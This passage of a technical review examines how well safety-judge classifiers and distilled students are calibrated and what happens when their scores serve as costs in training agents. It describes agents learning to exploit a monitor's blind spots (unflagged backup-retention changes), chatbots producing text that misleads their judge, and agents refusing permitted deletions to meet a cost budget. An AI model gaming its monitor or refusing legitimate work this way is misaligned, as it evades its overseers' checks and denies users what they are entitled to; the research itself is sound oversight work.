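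*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that training a student to match its teacher's probabilities transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration, so even calibrated soft labels don't guarantee a calibrated student.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, trained a guard to predict from the first few words of a chatbot's answer whether the full answer would be unsafe. For each opening, they generated 16 continuations, had a judge model label each one, and used the share labelled unsafe as the soft label. On one combination of chatbot and dataset, the guard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the best guard of the existing types. The comparison favours their guard because the test targets came from the same judge and procedure as its training targets. The result shows that a student can closely match how often a judge labels answers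 unsafe, but not whether the judge is right. Sixteen samples are also too few to estimate small risks from a single opening. If the risk is 1%, the target is zero about 85% of the time, so the student has to recover the 1% by averaging over many similar openings.

### When hazards become rarer

Scores also depend on how common hazards were in the training data. Let hazards make up a share $\pi$ of the training data and $\pi'$ of the steps in use. If hazardous steps and harmless steps otherwise look the same as before, a risk of $p$ in training becomes a risk of $p'$ in use, where

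$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)} .$$

About 32% of the corpus that da Cruz Filho and colleagues used for distillation is unsafe. Suppose a student is perfectly calibrated on such a mix and then scores a log in which one step in 1,000 is hazardous. The factor on the right is about 0.002, so a step that the student scores at 90% has a true risk of about 1.9%. The developer can use the formula to correct the scores, but this requires an estimate of $\pi'$, which keeps changing if the agent is learning to avoid hazards.

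The formula doesn't help if the inputs change. *UniGuard* set a confidence threshold on development data and let the guard decide only the cases above it. When the guard was trained without a calibration loss, most agent steps and custom policies fell below the threshold and would have needed a reviewer. Adding the calibration loss made the threshold carry over better.

### What class rebalancing does to a 1% risk

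The class weights that rescued self-harm detection in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' recipe change the scores in a similar way. With a weight of $w$ on positive examples, the expected loss on a step with true risk $p$ is

$$-\,w\,p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

The derivative with respect to $q$ is zero when $wp/q=(1-p)/(1-q)$, which gives the best score:

$$q^{*}=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

Self-harm has a weight of about 8.6, so the best score for a 1% risk is $0.086/(0.086+0.99)$, or about 8%. A 10% risk gets a score of 49%, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nearly everything with a risk above 10%. This helps catch a rare hazard, but if the developer uses the score as a cost, a hundred steps with a 1% risk each add up to eight expected violations instead of one.

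The developer can undo the effect by solving for $p$:

$$p=\frac{q}{q+w(1-q)} .$$

Each category needs its own correction. Under the recipe's square-root rule, a category with 10,000 examples gets a weight of about 3, so the score that minimizes the training loss for a 1% risk is about 3%. Without the correction, an agent would be penalized more for a 1% risk of self-harm than for a 1% risk of a more common harm, only because the training data contained fewer examples of self-harm.

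*Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) proves that inverting the formula gives calibrated probabilities if and only if the original scores were the best ones for the weighted loss. A student whose scores have also moved toward 0 and 1 because it memorised hard labels will stay overconfident after the correction. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues evaluate verdicts at a fixed threshold and do not report calibration error, so it is unclear how closely their students' scores follow the formula.

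### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

The broadest measurements of calibration in safety classifiers come from Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine guard models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, some on users' prompts and all on chatbots' responses. They also tried two ways of correcting calibration without retraining the models.

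Temperature scaling applies to the finished classifier the same division by a temperature $T$ that distillation uses to soften labels. A raw score $z$ becomes the probability

$$q_T=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}} .$$

With $T=2$, a score of 99% becomes 91% and a score of 1% becomes 9%. A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it. The order of the steps and every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples.

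Contextual calibration needs no labels. The developer gives the guard an input without content, such as a single space, and divides the probability of each verdict on a real prompt by its probability on that blank input. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 9.5% chance of being unsafe, so the correction raises a score of 20% unsafe on a real prompt to about 70%. Unlike temperature scaling, this method can reverse verdicts.

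The table shows average ECE for four of the guards. WildGuard had the lowest original error on prompts and MD-Judge the lowest on responses.

| Guard | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
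| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| MD-Judge | | | | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI Moderation and 68.1% on HarmBench's prompts. Most of the guards were overconfident, and several had confidence above 90% in most of their verdicts.

Llama Guard 3 was the judge in two of the distillation studies described earlier. On WildGuardMix prompts, its ECE was 20.5%. It missed 34.9% of the harmful prompts but raised false alarms on only 4.4% of the harmless ones. A student that copied its probabilities on such prompts would probably learn to give harmful requests too high a probability of being safe.

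Calibration got worse under attack. ECE ranged from 34.9% to 69.3% on prompts rewritten to get past a chatbot's safety training, and from 12.1% to 30.8% on the responses to those prompts. WildGuard had the lowest ECE on the prompts, 34.9%, and an F1 of 92.8%. An F1 that high means that at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, so confident mistakes alone can't produce an ECE of 34.9%. Unless one of the figures is mistaken, WildGuard must also have had low confidence in many correct verdicts.

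Calibration also varied with the source of the response. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on answers from one chatbot and 39.4% on answers from another. These groups had only 62 and 33 answers, and small samples tend to inflate ECE, but the difference is too large to ignore if the agent's style will change during training.

Guard models showed biases unrelated to content when given near-empty inputs. The more defensive of two NVIDIA guards gave a blank prompt only a 29.4% probability of being safe. For the first Llama Guard, replacing the blank with the single word "unsafe" lowered this probability from 75.5% to 18.2%.

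Neither fix solved the problem. Contextual calibration lowered the average error on prompts for every guard except WildGuard, but often raised it on responses. Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine guards on responses, usually by three percentage points or less. One reason for the small gains is that Liu and colleagues chose each temperature on XSTest and applied it to all the other benchmarks. When they instead chose it on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data, Llama Guard 3's error on that benchmark's test prompts fell from 20.5% to 16.4%, compared with 20.4% using the temperature from XSTest.

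Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, got much larger gains from the same method. A single temperature per model cut the ECE of six general-purpose language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu chose each temperature on one half of a mixed set of safety examples and measured the error on the other half, so both halves had the same mix of topics and share of harmful items. An agent's log rarely matches the examples used to set the temperature that closely. A developer who wants gains of that size needs gold labels from the log itself, and probably new ones as the agent changes.

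### Judges compared with their students

Liu and colleagues compared guards with one another, so their results don't show how much calibration a student loses relative to its judge. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report calibration for both a safety judge and a student trained on its verdicts.

The nearest comparison is by Wang, Deng and Yang, who studied ratings of texts for qualities such as politeness, formality and hate speech. They asked GPT-5-nano for a rating and its confidence in that rating. They turned each answer into a soft label by assigning the stated confidence to the chosen rating and dividing the remaining probability among the other ratings, then trained a BERT encoder on these labels.

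| | GPT-5-nano ECE | Student ECE | GPT-5-nano Brier | Student Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 65.9% | 46.8% | 0.539 | 0.363 |
| Politeness | 36.5% | 10.6% | 0.391 | 0.249 |
| Average of nine datasets | 40.3% | 22.8% | 0.376 | 0.248 |

The student was better calibrated than its teacher on all nine datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the student averages out the noise in the teacher's stated confidence. The comparison is not exact, because the teacher's confidence is a number the language model generated as text, while the student's is a probability computed by the encoder. On hate speech, the topic closest to safety, the student's confidence was still off by almost 47 points on average.

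In the algebra experiment, the gap between confidence and accuracy also shrank, from about 30 points in the teacher to about 21 in the student, so distillation does not always make overconfidence worse. But the students in both experiments inherited a lot of it, and neither experiment involved a rare hazard.

Some evidence suggests that small guards have less stable scores than large ones. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reworded responses without changing their meaning and found that the scores of smaller guards varied more. A guard that gives scores of 10% and 70% to two descriptions of the same action must be wrong about at least one of them, but its scores could still look well calibrated when averaged over many wordings.

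### What one temperature cannot repair

A temperature moves scores above and below 50% in opposite directions, so it can't undo the error from rebalancing, which moves every score the same way. The table uses the weight of 8.6 and a temperature of about 0.53, the value that corrects the score for a 1% risk.

| True risk | Score after rebalancing | After temperature scaling | After the inverse formula |
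|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 49% | 48% | 10% |
| 50% | 90% | 98% | 50% |

The temperature fixes the first row, barely changes the second and makes the third worse.

Confident misses on a rare hazard are a harder problem, and the ECE may not reveal them. Suppose that ten of the 45 hazards in the low band of the 10,000-step log are changes that shorten a backup's retention period, and that the student scores each at 1%. It understates their risk by 99 points. Yet the average score in that band is 1% and the hazard rate is 0.5%, so the student appears to overstate risk slightly. Even in a band of their own, the ten steps would add only 0.1 points to the ECE, because they make up 0.1% of the log.

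Among the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 12.7%, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. The hazard in this case was not rare. Calculating ECE separately for harmful and harmless items can reveal calibration errors that are hidden in the overall figure. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged almost everything, had an ECE of 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on harmless ones.

Lek and colleagues measure confident mistakes as the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with confidence above 90%. In their tests, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard classified well, but their confidence was less reliable than that of the researchers' own guard, and Qwen3Guard made many confident mistakes. This measure has the same weakness as ECE for rare hazards, so a developer would have to compute it separately for backup changes.

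No temperature can fix those ten misses. A temperature of 2 would raise their scores from 1% to about 9%, but if the other steps in the band also score 1%, their scores would rise equally, and the band's expected violations would go from 90 to about 820. No temperature would raise the ten scores above 50%. The temperature that best calibrates the low band is about 0.87, which lowers the ten scores to 0.5% and so halves the expected harm calculated for a step that destroys backups.

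Any other correction that uses only the score has the same limit, because it gives two steps with equal scores the same new score. To separate a backup change from a harmless edit, the developer needs other information about the step, such as the setting the command alters. With gold labels for a sample of backup changes, the developer could compare those changes' average score with the share that are hazardous, and add the misses to the student's training data.

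## What the errors do when the student supplies a cost at every step

A developer can use the same student to filter an agent's steps or to supply a cost during the agent's training. A filter blocks the steps it flags without changing the agent, so each miss lets one hazard through and each false alarm interrupts one piece of work. When the student supplies the cost, the agent learns from it. The agent tries many ways of doing a task and keeps those that earn reward at low cost, including any to which the student wrongly assigns a low cost. Errors that would be tolerable in a filter can therefore do serious damage in training, although some kinds of error do less damage than their number suggests.

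### Meeting the budget without removing a hazard

The million-step log from the file agent contains 5,000 episodes of 200 steps. If all the judge's verdicts are correct, the agent commits an average of 0.20 violations per episode. The student's average is close, at 0.18, but only 0.08 of that comes from real violations and the other 0.10 comes from false alarms.

Suppose the cost budget is 0.10 and 400 of the student's 500 false alarms fall on deletions that the user asked for. A student might flag these deletions because its input omits the user's messages, or because it reacts to alarming words, as the cost model from Safe RLHF did. If the agent refuses those requests, its reported cost falls by 0.08 and it meets the budget.

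| What the agent does | Reported cost per episode | True violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as it did before training | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Refuses the permitted deletions that the student flags | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Avoids the violations that the student catches | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Avoids everything that the student flags | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The second and third rows meet the budget equally well, and training favours whichever loses less reward. Refusing a user's request normally loses some reward, which counts in favour of the third row. But if forbidden deletions help the agent finish many other tasks, refusing a few requests may lose less reward than giving up the deletions. Tightening the budget to zero still leaves 0.12 violations per episode, because the student does not detect them. With the judge's own verdicts as the cost, a budget of 0.10 would force true violations down to 0.10.

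### Why a miss is worse than noise

Constrained training often enforces a budget by scoring each action as $r-\lambda\hat c$, where $r$ is the reward, $\hat c$ is the student's cost, and the weight $\lambda$ rises while the agent is over budget. Suppose shortening a backup's retention period frees disk space and earns a reward of 1. If the student flags the action ($\hat c=1$), a weight of 5 makes it worth −4, and the agent learns to avoid it. If the student passes it ($\hat c=0$), it is worth 1 at any weight. Raising the weight therefore makes the agent more cautious only about actions the student flags, including permitted ones.

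Using the student's raw score as the cost helps with some misses. At a weight of 5, a violation scored at 30% gets a cost of 1.5, which is enough to deter the agent. But a violation scored at 1% gets a cost of only 0.05, and the weight would have to exceed 100 for the cost to outweigh the reward of 1. At that weight, every harmless edit scored at 1% would also get a cost above 1.

Misses also tend to repeat, because a classifier gives the same input the same score every time and usually gives similar inputs similar scores. If a student with 40% recall missed violations at random, it would flag at least one of ten retention changes 99.4% of the time. But if it has learned to treat retention changes as ordinary edits, it flags none of them, and more episodes only reinforce the agent's estimate that the action has zero cost.

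Finally, training changes the agent's behavior, so it no longer matches the log on which the developer measured agreement. In that log, the student catches only 10% of irreversible actions. Suppose the agent stops making the forbidden deletions that the student catches and frees the same space by shortening retention periods. True violations stay at 0.20 per episode, but the reported cost falls to about 0.11, just above the budget. The student's recall drops from 40% to about 4%, although the student is unchanged, and its agreement with the judge falls only from 99.89% to 99.85%.

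### When the errors cancel

An imperfect student can still be worth training on when the developer can run the large judge on only a small fraction of the steps. Judging 1% of the steps would find about ten of the 1,000 violations, while the student finds 400. Counting each judged violation a hundred times would give an unbiased estimate of the average cost, 0.20, but with a standard error of about 0.06 over 5,000 episodes, compared with 0.006 for the student's 0.18. An agent learning which actions are forbidden may well learn more from the student's 400 correct and 500 wrong penalties than from ten correct ones.

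Random errors also do much less harm than repeated ones. Suppose the student has the same recall $R$ and false-positive rate $f$ on every kind of step, and makes each error independently. For an episode of $T$ steps with an average of $h$ violations, the expected reported cost is

$$f\,(T-h)+R\,h=fT+(R-f)\,h .$$

With the student's figures, the cost is about $0.10+0.40h$, which gives 0.18 when $h$ is 0.20. The first term is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can lower the cost only by committing fewer violations. The counts in the log are the same as before, but a budget of 0.10, which previously left every violation in place, would now require the agent to commit almost none. A developer willing to accept 0.10 violations per episode should set the budget at 0.14.

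*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* shows how a classifier can learn despite noisy labels. In some of its experiments, an evaluator marks a whole run unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe, and every state in the run gets that label. The best classifier then estimates the probability that a state is safe as $d_g/(d_g+d_b)$, where $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often the state occurs in safe and unsafe runs. As with a judge's random mistakes, a few wrong labels do no harm, but the classifier will still flag a harmless state that usually occurs in unsafe runs.

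That mistake is a false alarm, and the paper proves that false alarms alone can't break the budget. If the learned cost $\hat c_t$ is at least as high as the true cost $c_t$ at every step, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\hat c_t\Big]\le d ,$$

so any agent that meets the budget on the learned cost also meets it on the true one. The agent may refuse a lot of permitted work, but it will be safe. The proof assumes that the labelled data covers every state, which rules out a novel hazard.

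Whether the student's errors are tolerable depends less on their number than on whether the agent can choose among them. If every way of committing a violation carries a similar chance of a penalty, the errors mostly average out. But if one way reliably goes unpenalized, the agent can learn to use it during training, and a lower error rate elsewhere won't prevent this.

### What happens to the error rate during training

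Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured a grader's errors while a model was learning from its grades (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot to answer medical and science questions. A grading model checked each answer against a list of criteria and gave credit for those it met. One version of the chatbot learned from a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another from a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Neither grader was distilled from the other. Wrongly giving credit has the same effect here as missing a hazard, because the model benefits from the error.

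At each checkpoint, the researchers asked three frontier models to check the criteria that the grader had just started giving credit for. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

| Grader | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
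| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The last two columns have different denominators, because agreement covers all criteria and the final column covers only new credits. Even so, the weak grader's 17% disagreement in medicine was little indication that nearly two-thirds of the new credits would be wrong. On a separate medical benchmark, the chatbot trained on the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other chatbot was still improving at the end.

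The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. The most common error, about a third of the total, was giving credit to an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The strong grader's error rate stayed flat, which is encouraging for a developer choosing a student because it shows that an imperfect grader doesn't have to get worse under training. In this experiment, the behaviour changed somewhere between 83% and 92% agreement.

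Agreement poorly predicts where that change happens, according to the experiment that comes closest to comparing a judge with its own students. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026) had gpt-oss-120b score the quality of chatbot answers from 0 to 9 and trained smaller judges on those scores. They then trained chatbots on the smaller judges' scores and had the large judge assess the results. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Alpha corrects agreement for chance, much as kappa does.

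| Small judge | Agreement with large judge | Large judge's scores after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, given the large judge's criteria | 89.7 | low |
| 4 billion, reasons, learned from verdicts only | 85.1 | low |
| 4 billion, reasons, learned from the large judge's reasoning | 85.9 | high |
| 8 billion, reasons, learned from the large judge's reasoning | 89.3 | high |

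The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite results. The 14-billion-parameter judge with the highest agreement in the table failed. Among judges without reasoning, using a larger model delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot didn't prevent it either.

Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the best-scoring chatbot had learned to produce text that misled the large judge instead of helping the user, so its high scores did not reflect better answers. Rewriting the large judge's instructions did not stop it, and the same text also scored well with a different judge on a public benchmark. The students that reasoned like their judge seem to have passed on its weaknesses. A developer who relied only on the large judge would have concluded that distillation lost nothing.

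These students are also large for safety classifiers, and they scored helpfulness on a scale instead of labeling answers safe or unsafe. The results still make it hard to argue that high agreement on recorded answers shows a student is ready to train an agent.

### Probabilities and binary verdicts as rewards

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested the safety judge Jev directly as a source of reward. Jev is a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful and generates no text. The researchers trained two chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and on harmful prompts the reward was one minus that probability. Each exchange was a single prompt and response, so the results cover chat, not agents acting over many steps.

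Before training, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful responses with at least 93% confidence and raised no false alarms at that confidence. All of its confident errors were therefore ones that a model in training could exploit. To see whether the model did so, the researchers tracked the harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, both as a share of all harmful responses and as a share of all responses to harmful prompts. The second share is closer to the amount of harm that gets through. A separate guard model, Qwen3Guard, classified the responses as harmful or not.

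The amount of harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs that used its probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven of them. In one Llama run, missed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses. Its share of the remaining harm rose from 14% to 18% in the same run, because training removed the harm Jev detected faster than the harm it missed. A developer who tracked only the share would have thought that the chatbot was learning to evade the judge, even though total harm had fallen by much more than half.

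The result reversed when the researchers turned the same judge's scores into verdicts, giving a reward of 1 to any response scored below 0.5 and 0 to the rest. The table shows results for Llama, with two runs for each type of reward. Before training, Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench, the share of harmful requests that succeeded, was 28.7%.

| Reward | Confidently passed harm, early to late in training | Attack success rate at the end |
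|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48% to 0.54%; 1.74% to 1.30% | 4.0%; 15.3% |
| Jev's verdict | 2.41% to 3.93%; 2.00% to 3.74% | 16.3%; 16.7% |

Both rewards made the chatbot safer on HarmBench, but under the binary reward, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed rose significantly in both runs. A developer relying on HarmBench would have accepted either reward.

Part of the explanation may be how the training algorithm uses the reward. It samples eight responses to a prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. All eight rewards were equal, leaving nothing to learn from, for 92% of the harmful prompts when the reward was binary and for 70–75% when it was the probability. When the binary rewards differed, the differences were about seven times as large as those between probabilities early in training. A developer who distils a judge into a student should probably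 keep the student's score as the cost, provided it is calibrated well enough for the budget to be meaningful.

Whether a probability is safe to train on may depend on the judge that produces it. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard and kept the probability reward, confidently passed harm did not change as measured by Qwen3Guard. As measured by a second reference model, it rose in both runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Many of the harmful responses began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

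The absolute amounts are also uncertain. Two annotators examined 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, and only 13.3% received a final label of harmful. The annotators often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.21 over the whole audit. In some runs, the researchers had sent Jev's uncertain cases to a stronger judge, GPT-4o-mini. It caught none of the ten confidently passed responses that the annotators labeled harmful, and two frontier models caught one.

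The chatbots also became less useful as they became safer. Every checkpoint of the Llama chatbot trained only on Jev's probabilities lost to the untrained model in a comparison of general answers. On a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the Qwen chatbot's refusal rate rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in the other. The file agent similarly refused permitted deletions. Adding a reward for helpfulness fixed the general answers for Llama but not for Qwen.

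### Guards for an agent's steps

Guards built for agents are closer to the file agent's situation, but their developers have tested them as filters. *StepGuard* (Zheng et al.) compared guards on two tasks: judging a whole run after it ended and judging a single step before it happened. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Model | Whole runs | Single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a general model | 63.3 | 69.2 |
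| AgentDoG, a guard built on Qwen3-4B | 77.8 | 61.1 |
| StepGuard, also built on Qwen3-4B | 83.3 | 84.1 |

Training raised AgentDoG's score on whole runs by 14.5 points but lowered its score on single steps by 8.1 points. A developer who chose it for its score on whole runs would get a worse source of step costs than the general model it came from. The main problem is false alarms. In a separate breakdown, AgentDoG was right on 98.8% of unsafe examples but only 26.5% of safe ones. If the file agent's ordinary steps were as hard to judge as those examples, an episode of 200 safe steps would collect about 147 false penalties. The file agent's steps are presumably easier, but not by enough to make a budget of 0.10 realistic.

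StepGuard does better partly because of how Zheng and colleagues built its training data. They generated runs that share the same history and then split at one risky step, with the agent taking the unsafe action in one version and declining it or finding a safe alternative in others. They added harmless runs that use the same tools, so that the guard could not identify unsafe runs by a tool's name alone. In a test of the training method, the guard correctly classified 78.4% of safe examples and 86.4% of unsafe ones. As a filter, it cut the success rate of attacks on an agent by 77.3% on average across two benchmarks, while lowering the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by only 2.8 percentage points. On a third benchmark, which includes both deliberately harmful and benign tasks, the completion rate for benign tasks dropped from 70.9% to 52.8%.

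When a filter wrongly blocks a step, the agent can often try another route, which may be one reason ordinary tasks suffered so little. If the classifier's output is used as a cost instead, a false-alarm rate of 21.6% on safe steps would add about 43 false penalties to an episode of 200 safe steps. Nobody has reported training an agent against StepGuard, so how an agent would respond to these penalties is unknown.

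Assigning a cost to each step also requires deciding which step to blame. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, had to make this decision because most agent benchmarks label only whole runs. They wrote rules for each of four benchmarks, had a language model propose a label for every step, and had two people review the labels independently. They define the first hazardous step as the earliest one whose action would directly cause harm. In one of their examples, an agent finds an internal file, moves it into a shared workspace and later creates a public link. Creating the link is the first hazardous step because only the link exposes the file, although the earlier steps made the exposure possible.

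These labels let Lin and colleagues check when a guard intervenes as well as whether it does. DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, the benchmark it was trained on, but in only 34.8% on another benchmark, ASSE-Security. Its F1 for whole runs fell much less, from 96.4% to 82.9%. Judging from the percentages, the SafetyDrift test seems to have included only about 27 unsafe runs, so its results are imprecise.

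Early warning is an advantage in a filter but can distort a cost. DreamGuard learns to raise its risk score before the hazard, with a target for step $t$ of

$$\exp\!\big(-(t_{\text{haz}}-t-1)/\rho\big),$$

where $t_{\text{haz}}$ is the first hazardous step and $\rho$ sets how quickly the warning fades at earlier steps. With $\rho=2$ and a warning period of three steps, the targets before the hazard are 0.37, 0.61 and 1, and the hazard itself adds another 1. If a developer used these scores as costs, one violation would use up the budget for three. The agent would also pay for finding internal files in runs where it never shares them. Since the learning algorithm already passes some of a later cost back to the steps that led to it, charging the first hazardous step alone is probably better.

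### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment seems to have trained one agent against a safety judge and an identical agent against that judge's student, though a limited search could have missed one. The closest results for agents come from simulated robots. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* froze a classifier that had learned costs while one robot was training, used it to train a second robot with a different body, and compared that second robot with one trained on the true cost.

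| Task | Return, true cost | Return, learned cost | Safety, true cost | Safety, learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2.69 | 2.00 | 0.63% violations | 0.18% violations |
| Goal (budget 40) | 1.45 | 1.20 | cost of 40.9 | cost of 37.3 |

The learned cost made the robots slightly less successful but no less safe, as extra false alarms would. With three runs per setting, the differences on the Goal task are within the noise. The results support the view that a frozen student can be good enough, but the evaluator was a script with access to the exact cost, and the tasks involved hazards such as obstacles and boundaries, not rules that depend on what a user said twenty steps earlier.

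A direct test would train three copies of the file agent with the same reward, budget and number of training steps. The first copy would get its costs from the judge, the second from the student, and the third from the judge's verdicts with random errors added at the student's rates of misses and false alarms. If the second agent ends up more dangerous than the third, the harm comes from which errors the student makes rather than how many.

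The comparison would have to use gold labels, because an agent trained on the judge may have learned to exploit it. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.20 and 0.10 violations per episode requires about 235 fresh episodes for each agent, and each version should be trained several times because runs vary. At the speed of a slow reasoning guard, the judge would need about nine days per run to produce its million verdicts. That is expensive, but a company that trains agents could easily afford it.

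### Judging fresh steps during training

A developer can update the student while the agent trains, instead of relying only on the old log. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, training cycles through collecting runs, sending some of them to the evaluator, updating the classifier with the new labels, and improving the agent. The method compresses each state into a short code, which similar states usually share, and keeps a count of the codes the evaluator has already seen. It sends a run to the evaluator if the run contains enough states with new codes, so the number of queries falls automatically as the agent's behavior stabilizes. With about 1,950 queries, this worked better than using 2,000 on random runs or on the runs where the classifier was least certain.

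For the file agent, the method works only if the code records the details that matter. If it records that the agent edited a settings file but not which setting changed, a change to the retention setting looks familiar and never reaches the judge. Routing by the student's score would miss that change too.

A random sample does not have this blind spot, and it can show whether the agent is within its budget. If the judge checks 200 complete episodes, or 40,000 steps, it should find about 40 violations when the true rate is 0.20 per episode and about 20 when it is 0.10. That difference is large enough to tell the two rates apart, and the check takes about nine hours at the reasoning guard's speed. The missed violations in the sample can then be added to the student's training data. Counting the agent's commands takes even less computation. In the example where the agent switched to shortening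 retention periods, irreversible actions became about nine times as common, which a developer could notice without calling the judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose another warning sign that needs no judge. They show the model the grading criteria, let it answer, and measure how likely it would have been to give the same answers without seeing the criteria. This likelihood rises as the model absorbs the criteria. In their four runs, its correlation with the frontier panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the likelihood stopped improving midway through training while the grader's scores kept rising. Researchers could run the same test on an agent, with the written safety rule in place of the criteria, although nobody seems to have tried it.

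Each update to the student creates a new cost function, so the developer needs to retest it. When a new version of the judge used in *Jev-as-a-Reward* came out, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 test items for 14 cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2–99.3% of verdicts, and the number of confident misses went from 30 to 29. The researchers also recommend repeating the training runs after every such change, because a fixed set of responses cannot show what a model will learn to do under the new scores.
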